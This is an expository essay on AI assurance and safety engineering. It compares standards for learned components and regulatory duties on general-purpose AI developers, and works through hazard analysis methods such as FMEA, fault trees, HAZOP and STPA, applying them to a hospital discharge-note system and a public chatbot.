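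Bloomfield and Rushby break conventional safety engineering into eight steps. The examples in this table are mostly for an autopilot.

| Step | Example | Hard for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, weather, sensors and crew | General-purpose models |
| 2. System requirements | Hold the altitude within a set range | General-purpose models |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Identify an uncommanded pitch down | General-purpose models |
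| 4. Safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | General-purpose models |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | General-purpose models |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the autopilot will work | All learned components |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build it and show that it satisfies the safety requirements | All learned components |
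| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the other steps justify trust | Both, because it relies on the other steps |

For the runway detector, the first five steps are much the same as for any other equipment. Engineers know how fast the aircraft approaches and what could happen if the detector missed a runway or reported one that wasn't there. The problems start at step 6, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels how to tell a runway from a motorway. That is why the engineers chose machine learning.

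For a general-purpose model, Bloomfield and Rushby assign the first five steps to whoever builds an application on it. The hospital can describe its wards and work out what a wrong dose in a discharge note might do, but the model's developer can't do this for every customer. Similarly, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. Good development practices still matter, just as good metal matters to an aircraft maker, but Bloomfield and Rushby find that much discussion of AI assurance concerns this general quality and neglects the hazards of any particular use.

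But the developer, who can inspect the training, does not know the hazards. The hospital does, but it cannot inspect the training. The developer of a public chatbot also builds the application, so it is responsible for the first five steps, in an environment where anyone with a phone can be a user.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude that regulators should concentrate on deployed systems and require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms. They would give up trying to make the models themselves safe. This seems right for the hospital but less convincing for harms that need no surrounding system, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such a harm can come from a model's capabilities without any failure.

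Some researchers hope to replace the missing trace with a proof. In their proposals, known as "Guaranteed Safe AI", a verifier would check an AI system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals speculative and think they explicitly cover only steps 1, 4 and 7. They leave out hazard analysis and requirements validation, which are among the steps that fail most often. For example, a proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5.

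### Standards for learned components

Safety standards committees have mostly responded by adding rules about data and training, while keeping the learned component's task narrow.

In 2019, a joint committee of the American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on an aviation guideline, ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, outlines a draft. Engineers define a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing they need, and assure it as a single item. They still begin by analysing the hazards of the aircraft's functions, and they cannot use the guideline if that analysis calls for assurance level A or B, the two strictest. The model must learn from labelled examples before it enters service and must not change afterwards. At the time of the presentation,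 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the guideline as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA's guidance introduces "learning assurance". As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the developer specifies what the data should contain, checks that they are complete and correctly labelled, tests the model on separate data, and records how each version of the model came from the raw data. This restores some traceability, but only from the requirement to the data. For example, a reviewer who asks about rain can look for the rainy images, and may find only 12, all from one airport.

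She may also find thousands of them and still miss a problem. Suppose the approach lights happened to be on in every rainy image. The network might learn to look for the lights. If the engineers collected the test images in the same way, the network would pass its tests and then overlook an unlit runway. The problem is similar to checking a program against a mistaken requirement, except that the mistake isn't written down where a reviewer could read it.

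EASA also wants developers to quantify generalisation, or how well a model performs on inputs it has not seen. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, the rule of three supports only the claim that its error rate is at most 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, a network with that error rate would make a mistake every five or six minutes. The rest of the system has to handle these mistakes, perhaps by waiting until several images give the same result, which helps only if the mistakes don't persist from one image to the next.

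None of EASA's general rules for AI are final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, they address supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for a later extension. A further proposal would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September as still moving towards such requirements. A separate draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a person present. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

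The FAA started from individual products instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The FAA and Collins agreed, on record, what evidence was needed to certify the network at level D. This account comes from a paper that a Collins engineer co-wrote. The case is also favourable because the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so the engineers could presumably compare the network's answers with the algorithm's.

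For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers the use of AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods and risk factors but imposes no requirements. The TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements, and BSI, the British standards body, gives it the same scope as the report. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on its draft of the part with examples closed in April 2026.

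In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 for carmakers that use AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Engineers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the data sets to meet those requirements, build an assurance argument and monitor the component after release.

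All of these documents are written for a bounded function, such as finding a runway, closing a valve or detecting a pedestrian. The aviation drafts also exclude learned components from the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The exclusion is a precaution because the technology is new, and EASA intends to revisit it as methods improve. No measurement has shown that learned components fail too often for level B. Still, the people with the most experience of process assurance do not yet trust it to justify a learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

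EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants for the boundaries of a system's intended domain and for the uses that should be ruled out. A developer of general-purpose AI could list prohibited uses but would struggle to give the boundaries, because every use not on the list would be inside the domain.

### Duties on developers of general-purpose AI

The process duties on these developers mostly concern how a company manages risk. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in December 2023, requires companies that adopt it to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct the problems they find. An outside body can certify that a company does this, but the certificate covers the management system, not the model. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail, so two certified companies could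 release models that differ greatly in safety.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. A signatory must identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, take measures against them and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The signatory must also evaluate the model, normally with help from independent outsiders. These evaluations provide evidence about the model itself as well as the process used to develop it.

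California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company can face a fine for breaking its framework, but it writes the framework itself, and a vague one is easier to comply with than a precise one. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits, which should make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it, though a company with a weak framework can still pass.

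OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is an example of such a document. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a claim of certification.

Some of the commitments are easy to audit. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months and decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. For each model, it will record why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. This last commitment is valuable because it gives later reviewers a stated justification they can recheck when conditions change, which the Ariane source code did not.

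Other commitments are harder to check. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An auditor can confirm that someone looked at the evidence and made the judgment, but two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both comply. OpenAI "may" consult external experts, so consulting nobody would not breach this provision. It has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory.

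A fixed pass mark would be easier to audit, but it might lead to worse decisions. If an evaluation turned out to have a flaw, a company bound by the pass mark would have to ignore the flaw. OpenAI's approach lets its staff take the quality of the tests into account, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. However, outsiders have to trust the staff's judgment.

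For each of these duties, what an auditor can verify is some distance from a conclusion about the model:

| Duty | What an auditor can verify | What follows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems | Nothing definite about any one model |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | The company assessed the risks, evaluated the model and reported the results | The model behaved as reported in those evaluations |
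| California's SB 53 | The company published a framework and followed it | The model received the checks that the company had promised |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company kept up its safety procedures during the year | Models released that year went through those procedures |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI ran its evaluations, recorded its reasons and kept to its dates | OpenAI's staff judged the risk acceptable, for reasons on record |

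Timing weakens the link further. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so an audit of its development remains relevant. An AI developer may release several models between yearly audits, and by the time the auditor reports, customers may have moved on to a model the audit did not cover.

These duties also avoid the need to know the environment in which a model will be used by selecting a few severe harms in advance. OpenAI's framework covers cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bloomfield and Rushby think assuming the worst case is a plausible response to not knowing how people will use a model. But they objected in 2024 that nobody had explained how the harms were chosen for international commitments that took the same approach. They also worried about minor harms that become intolerable when a widely used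 model repeats them on a vast scale. A developer can satisfy every procedure for its listed harms without examining such minor harms.

### What a good record can establish

There is still a strong case for demanding process evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby treat basic quality procedures and configuration management as the minimum for trusting any system. Suppose a developer tests a model, trains it further to make it more polite, and then releases it. The test results are then for a model that no customer is using. An auditor can rule this out by comparing a digital fingerprint of the released weights with one taken at the time of the test. She can do this without understanding how the model works, and the result is nearly certain.

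Records can rule out some other faults in the same way. They can show that the test questions were not in the training data, or that a particular set of documents on nerve agents was left out. The second finding rules out one source, but the model may have learned the same facts elsewhere.

Process evidence is also useful for finding neglect. Someone who knew nothing about aerodynamics could have seen from the revision letters alone that Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS was out of date. An auditor of an AI developer can look for an evaluation that predates the last round of training, or a safety objection that nobody answered. Either is a good reason to distrust the release. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the release is safe, because a careless company may keep records as complete as a careful one's.

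The most important use of process evidence may be to make test results credible. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives usable help with a certain dangerous request less than once in 1,000 attempts, and offers 3,000 attempts without a failure as evidence. This is enough by the rule of three, because a model that failed once in 1,000 attempts would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

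However, developers commonly adjust a model that fails a test and then try again. If they tested 20 versions, none of them any better than one failure in 1,000, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The developer could then release the version that passed and truthfully report 3,000 attempts without a failure. The report would look the same as one from a developer whose first version passed. An auditor with a complete log of the test runs would see the 19 other versions and ask for a fresh test.

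## How does hazard analysis work, and what does it miss?

A danger that nobody thought to test for won't appear in even a complete log of tests. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such dangers. They can start from the system's parts, a possible accident, the way a process should run, or the way people and computers control it, and the starting point affects what they find.

An imaginary vessel in a chemical plant holds toxic gas at a normal pressure of 10 bar and could rupture above 20 bar. Gas enters through a feed valve and leaves through an outlet pipe. If the outlet becomes blocked, the pressure rises. At 13 bar, a shutdown controller that reads a pressure sensor closes the feed valve. If the pressure still reaches 16 bar, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and gas escapes up a tall stack. An operator can bypass the controller while the plant is starting up, because the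 pressure swings during that time.

### Starting from the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component, the ways in which each could fail, and the effect of each failure on the system. Part of the list for the vessel might be:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | Sticks at its last reading | The controller doesn't react to a rise, so only the relief valve protects the vessel |
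| Feed valve | Sticks open | The controller's command does nothing, so only the relief valve protects the vessel |
| Relief valve | Sticks closed | None, until the shutdown also fails |
| Relief valve | Leaks | Toxic gas escapes slowly |

FMEA is good at finding mundane faults in single parts. A relief valve stuck closed gives no sign of the fault in normal operation, so the action in this row is to test the valve regularly. Someone thinking only about explosions could easily miss the leak.

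But FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. Each failure in the first three rows looks tolerable because another protection remains, but a stuck sensor and a stuck relief valve together could burst the vessel.

### Starting from the accident

A fault tree shows how events can combine to cause an accident. Engineers write the accident at the top, here "vessel ruptures", and ask what would have to happen to cause it. The outlet must become blocked, and the shutdown and the relief valve must both fail. The shutdown fails if the sensor, the controller or the feed valve fails. The engineers continue down these "and" and "or" branches until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate.

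Suppose the sensor and the relief valve connect to the vessel through the same short pipe. If deposits plug the pipe, neither can respond to the pressure in the vessel, and both protections fail. The event "pipe plugged" therefore appears under both the shutdown branch and the relief branch. An FMEA would reveal this shared cause only if its author thought of the pipe as a component.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can dominate the risk. Let each protection fail on one demand in 1,000, and call this probability p. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is p², or one in a million. Now let β be the share of each protection's failures that come from a shared cause, and assume that a shared cause always disables both. The chance that both fail becomes

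βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times the figure for independent failures. If the outlet becomes blocked once a year, the vessel would rupture about once in 20,000 years rather than once in a million.

The two terms are equal when β is about the same as p. Shared causes therefore account for most of the total once they cause more than about one failure in 1,000. No single plant has recorded enough failures to measure so small a share, so engineers usually estimate β from a checklist of factors such as physical separation and differences in design. Adding a third protection on the same pipe would hardly reduce the total, because the same plug would disable it too. Giving the relief valve its own pipe would help much more.

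The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner whose battery manufacturer had calculated that a lithium-ion cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system that could open valves to direct smoke out of the cabin, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move when the crew needed them.

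### Starting from the intended process

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant's drawings one section at a time. They combine guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature to form deviations such as "no flow". For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what protection exists.

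| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No flow out | The outlet becomes blocked | The pressure rises |
| Reverse flow in | The supply pressure drops | Toxic gas flows back into the supply line |
| Less temperature at the relief valve | Gas cools as it expands | Moisture freezes and plugs the stack |
| Liquid as well as gas | Vapour condenses in the feed pipe | The relief valve, sized for gas, cannot discharge the mixture fast enough |

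The reverse flow is a good example of what HAZOP adds. FMEA has no row for it because no part of the vessel has failed, and a fault tree for rupture doesn't include it because the flow doesn't burst the vessel.

HAZOP works best on systems in which something flows. Engineers have adapted its guidewords for software, but a prompt like "more pressure" doesn't naturally lead a team to ask what a program does with an odd reading, or what an operator thinks a warning light means.

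### Starting from control

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that treats safety as a matter of keeping a system under control.

The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. For a similar chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure. It then lists two hazards, an inability to make the product and a release of the toxic chemical. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than most of safety engineering does, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. A gas release is a hazard in this sense, but a wind blowing towards a town is not, because the plant's designers can't control the wind.

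This first step already identifies a hazard in an event that the fault tree for rupture counts as a success. When the relief valve opens as designed, it releases toxic gas.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. Here the operator can bypass or restore the controller, and the controller can close the feed valve. Feedback goes from the sensor to the controller, and from the controller to the operator's screen.

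In the third step, they take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for "close the feed valve":

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller leaves the valve open when the pressure passes 13 bar |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The controller closes the valve in normal running and stops production |
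| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller closes the valve so late that the relief valve opens first |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller lets the valve reopen while the outlet is still blocked |

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller might lose power, which FMEA would also find. Other scenarios can occur without anything breaking. For example, a programmer might have made the controller ignore any sudden jump in pressure because false readings had once caused needless shutdowns. If the outlet becomes blocked abruptly, the real pressure may jump too, and the controller will ignore it. In another scenario, an operator bypasses the controller during start-up and then goes off shift. Her replacement sees "controller healthy" on the screen, which means only that the controller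 has power, and assumes that the shutdown is active.

The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in a similar way. Its landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was normal, but it wasn't in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas explain that the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

STPA can also miss hazards that depend on physical layout. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure diagram does not typically show how close components are or how a fire would spread. A fire beneath the vessel might heat the gas and burn through the sensor's cable at the same time. An engineer could more easily notice the cable's route by walking round the plant than by studying the diagram.

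STPA does not provide probabilities. It assumes the worst case and lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard should prevent the harm, so that analysts don't dismiss a problem because they trust the safeguard. They can still rank the results by how bad the loss would be, but they need something like a fault tree to judge whether a probability of 5 in 100,000 is low enough.

### Comparing the methods

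Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. If they are right, there would be little reason to use the older methods except to calculate probabilities. The evidence for STPA is encouraging, but much of it comes from people who developed or promote the method.

In 2014, a team from MIT and Honeywell that included Leveson and Thomas compared STPA with ARP4761, the aviation industry's safety assessment guideline, which relies heavily on fault trees and FMEA. The team used STPA to analyse the aircraft wheel brake from the guideline's worked example. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, an announcement on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the conclusion that STPA identified hazards the standard process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

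The design of this comparison favoured STPA. The example in ARP4761 is meant to illustrate a procedure, and a real brake project would presumably go further. The team could also consult the earlier analysis. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* starts from the belief that the existing process is of limited use for complex, software-heavy aircraft. Ladkin (2014) replied on the mailing list that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but he was wary of generalising too far from it. He agreed that engineers need something better than the traditional methods.

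A blind test avoids some of these problems. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body, applied several hazard analysis methods to high pressure coolant injection, a nuclear plant system that pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes this as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons where analysts hadn't been told of a past accident, only STPA found its cause.

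A meeting transcript from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists Thomas with EPRI's team, so EPRI's study was not fully independent. Its conclusion was also more cautious than Leveson and Thomas's general claim. The study found that no single method, as it then stood, could deal with all the hazards of digital controls, and it suggested combining existing methods. A later method for nuclear plants, HAZCADS, combines STPA with fault trees.

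The most persuasive case comes from *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). By 2014, Rolls-Royce had applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system that had already passed the standard assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis found a potentially catastrophic common-cause failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to late design changes. The FAA approved control systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without STPA, and on two later occasions such systems shut down both engines in operation. Thomas and Van Houdt say that the causes, and the changes made after the second event, matched what STPA had identified years before.

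Here the analysis came before the events, so hindsight can't explain the match. But Thomas is describing a success of his own method, and the case appears in a list of selected uses of STPA. A fair evaluation would also count the accidents that STPA analyses failed to anticipate.

In Thomas and Van Houdt's main project, an FAA-sponsored evaluation, about 20 experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA and two other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. They then compared their results with in-service problems they had not known about. According to the report, they found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed. Most of the experts believed STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

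The project's conclusions came from surveys of the participants, who are well qualified to judge a method but were still giving opinions. The project also had no control group. If another 20 experts had spent the same time on a second FMEA, they would probably have found some new flaws too.

People outside the MIT group have also reported good results. NRC staff who tried STPA found real flaws in control-system designs that teams using traditional methods had missed. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared an STPA of a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant with the plant's existing risk model and called the method promising. At Google, two engineers used STPA to look for weaknesses in a service. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that they found defects, and that finding them earlier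 would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, but the analysis took the two engineers only five months of part-time work.

However, one comparison of FMEA and STPA analyses of the same forward collision avoidance system for cars found that the two methods gave similar results. STPA should have had an advantage, because the system contains plenty of software.

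STPA seems well worth adding for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions, but the evidence is too weak to justify dropping the older methods. It is also hard to separate a method's effect from its users' skill, since an STPA expert may be good at finding hazards by any method.

### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is reasonable as a claim about the types themselves, since a controller either fails to give a command or gives it, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But analysts still have to think of the situations in which closing the feed valve would be dangerous, and there is no proof that they have thought of them all. If the control structure omits a command, they won't consider it under any of the four types.

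So the result depends partly on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt say that "any safety analysis depends on the competence of the performers". They recommend that an STPA team include a facilitator, who typically needs years of experience with large projects. They add that personalities and biases matter, and that the best teams are comfortable discovering gaps in their own knowledge. For the vessel, a maintenance technician who has cleaned out a plugged pipe may contribute more than another specialist in the method.

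Comparing two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 dangerous scenarios, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The teams have 46 between them, so four are missing. But this estimate assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, just as programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes, and the overlap between their lists makes the search look more thorough than it was.

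The result also depends on where the analysts draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommend including whatever the designers can partly control. This is practical, but it can exclude something important. In one of their examples, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device also disabled every such car on the state's ferries, and service stopped until tow trucks could remove them. An analysis that considered only the car and the thief would have missed this problem, because the device worked exactly as intended.

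Engineers draw the boundary of the analysis around the machine and the people who operate it directly, leaving out the organisation and society around them. Bloomfield and Rushby think such narrow boundaries often contribute to accidents in which every component works correctly. A wider boundary would help, but each extension adds interactions to examine, and the analysts must stop somewhere.

Past experience also limits the search. An FMEA's list of failures comes mostly from earlier failures of similar parts, so it can omit an unfamiliar one, such as the repeated spikes on Qantas flight 72. STPA relies less on such lists, because analysts can ask what would happen if feedback were wrong without knowing how it might go wrong. They still need to know enough about the plant to recognise when the outcome would be dangerous.

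A fault tree's number inherits these doubts. The figure of 5 in 100,000 for the vessel covers only the causes in the tree. Suppose that the engineers are 99% sure they have included every important cause, and think that an omitted one would defeat both protections on one demand in 100. Their doubt then adds

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 10 in 100,000, which is twice the calculated risk. More precise failure data for the relief valve would not reduce it.

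### Learning from incidents

The list doesn't have to be complete at first. Engineers can repeat the analysis as the design develops and whenever an incident reveals something they missed. If a technician finds deposits in the shared pipe, the owner can add the scenario to the analysis and check every other vessel on the site. Over many years and many plants, this should make the analysis much better than any one team could make it.

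This reply is good for systems that change slowly and give warnings, but weaker if the first sign of a missing hazard is a disaster. It also relies on people reporting incidents and acting on them. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, nobody introduced preventive measures after the first of the two double engine shutdowns. The safety bulletin, new procedures and software change came only after the second.

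An analysis can also become misleading when the design changes, as happened when Boeing extended MCAS on the 737 MAX without revising its safety assessment. If a team records no new hazards for a long time, it may have found nearly all of them, or the same people may be asking the same questions each year.

### What a finished analysis does establish

A completed hazard analysis shows that particular people searched one version of a system for hazards, within a stated boundary and by a stated method, and found the ones listed. If they did the work properly, it also shows how the design deals with each hazard, or who accepted the remaining risk. The analysis is useful only if the search was serious, because a team can fill in every row of a table without much thought.

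The analysis also gives process assurance better requirements to work with, ones that engineers can check. In STPA, engineers write each requirement by reversing an unsafe action. For example, "the controller ignores a sudden real rise in pressure" becomes "the controller must close the feed valve within a set time, however fast the pressure rises". A tester can then simulate a sudden rise and see whether the valve closes in time.

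The analysis can show much more firmly that the design is not ready than that it is. If the engineers find one credible way for the vessel to burst and the design has no adequate protection against it, they know the design is not ready, however many other hazards they have missed.

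## Can hazards be identified for a system with no fixed use?

The engineers who analyse a pressure vessel know what gas it holds, how the plant runs and who works nearby. They need to know this because, as Bloomfield and Rushby stress, a system's hazards lie in its environment. A developer that sells a general-purpose AI model never sees its customers' workplaces, and some customers will invent uses that nobody had thought of during training.

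In the interview study *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), people who manage the risks of machine learning liked the structure that FMEA and STPA provide, but questioned how either method would work for a system with many applications or none defined, such as a large language model. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. Another doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, because its features have no clear boundaries.

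### One model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to draft discharge notes from patients' records. A doctor corrects and signs each note, which then goes to the patient and the family doctor.

An STPA of this arrangement might list three losses: a patient comes to harm after going home, private information reaches the wrong person, or doctors lose time. The main hazard is a signed note that misstates the patient's treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper, which can add phrases that nobody spoke. In medical records, this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs.

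The most important command is the doctor's signature, and the analysts look for situations in which it would be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The doctor leaves the note unsigned, and the family doctor doesn't learn that the dose of a blood thinner has changed |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The doctor signs a note that lists a drug the hospital has stopped |
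| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor signs before the last blood test comes back, and the note says that the patient's kidneys are healthy |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because signing is a single act |

The analysts then ask why a careful doctor would sign a wrong note. She may think the software copies the drug list from the pharmacy's records, when the model writes it from the ward notes. The screen may show the draft without the record, so checking takes effort. Or the supplier may have updated the model, and the new version may leave out drugs that the old one included.

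Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, treat changes like this update as a type of scenario unique to AI, because traditional STPA assumes that a system's capabilities stay fixed. They applied the method to three AI systems, including one that warns doctors of infection in premature babies. They also found that an AI tool's place in the control diagram can change. A doctor controls a tool that only advises her, but if the hospital requires her to follow its advice, the tool in effect controls her. Something similar could happen with discharge notes if managers allowed only 30 seconds to sign each one.

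Each scenario leads to a testable requirement. The software must take the drug list directly from the pharmacy's records and show every change beside its source. The hospital must test each new version of the model on a set of old cases before using it. If nobody can prevent an error, a weaker requirement may still help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with machine learning components, gives the example of requiring a system either to avoid producing faulty information or to warn the user when it does.

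Fixing the use also removes some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system for medical advice does not need to send its language model questions about how to make chemical weapons, and should be unable to. The hospital could restrict its software to sending the model patient records and one standard instruction.

### The same model in a public chat

Suppose the same model answers questions from anyone with a phone. The losses are still easy to write down, but the hazards are not, because STPA assumes the worst surrounding conditions. If a user asks how much of a medicine is lethal, the worst case is that the user is suicidal, so a correct answer is hazardous. By the same standard, directions to a street are hazardous because the user may be a stalker. Analysts who assume the worst about every user will class almost every useful answer as a hazard, but if they assume a typical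 user, they will overlook the people most at risk.

Looking for unsafe control actions does not solve this. Refusing the question about the medicine is unsafe if the user is a nurse checking a dose, and answering it is unsafe if the user is in despair. Both entries belong in the table, but the analysts can't turn them into a testable requirement because the two users may type the same words. The hospital software can look up whether doctors have stopped a drug, but the chatbot has no record of who is asking, and its developer rarely learns what the user did with the answer.

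The developer could reduce the problem by sorting conversations by use and analysing the hundred most common uses separately. This would probably reveal a good deal that needs fixing. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest considering how a poor or malicious human might perform in the same role, and how malicious people might treat the system. They think this should have warned Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Malicious users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down less than a day after its release.

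However, rare uses would remain. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a use that accounts for one in a million of them still comes up 100 times a day, and the analysts may never have heard of it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works better on the developer's actions than on the users'. The developer's staff set filters, release new versions, respond to complaints and can shut the service down, and these actions are few enough to list. An analyst can ask, without knowing anything about the users, what would happen if a filter stayed off after an update.

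### What researchers have tried

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI analysed Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. OpenAI first tested what Codex could do. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that this order may seem counter-intuitive, but a risk assessment normally relies on knowing a system's capabilities and limits, and nobody fully knew Codex's. The tests showed, for example, that Codex could reason about two or three related variables but struggled with four or more.

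They then rated each hazard from 1 to 4 for severity, with 1 the worst, and from A to E for probability, with E the least likely. One hazard was that Codex might help malicious people build weapons or aerospace systems that otherwise only states could build. They rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, which made it acceptable with management review. The E rating depended on Codex being able to write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks. At 1C, the same hazard would have been unacceptable, and OpenAI would have had to stop operations. Because a more capable model could invalidate the rating, Khlaaf and colleagues called for continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities.

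Testing a model's capabilities first can rule out some harms in every setting. But analysts still have to imagine how people might use each capability the model does have.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to professional artists' use of text-to-image models. Each analysis of a single stage took only 10 to 12 hours. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods identified a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and artists from those groups might then find the model less useful. STPA also covered coordination between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements to another too late.

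These results suggest that a first analysis can be useful and require few resources. The researchers present it as an illustration, though, and warn that results can differ drastically with the chosen scope. In the 2024 study, Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" of an image model was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They solved this by choosing a specific use, making and publishing a storyboard for a video, and drawing the boundary around that. Within this boundary, people could control harmful content through their prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

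Jatho and colleagues also studied systems with a definite use, applying STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Jatho's team found previously unrecognised hazards in both, arising from interactions between the technology and the people around it. These findings are encouraging for the hospital, but they are weak evidence that the method can cover a public chatbot.

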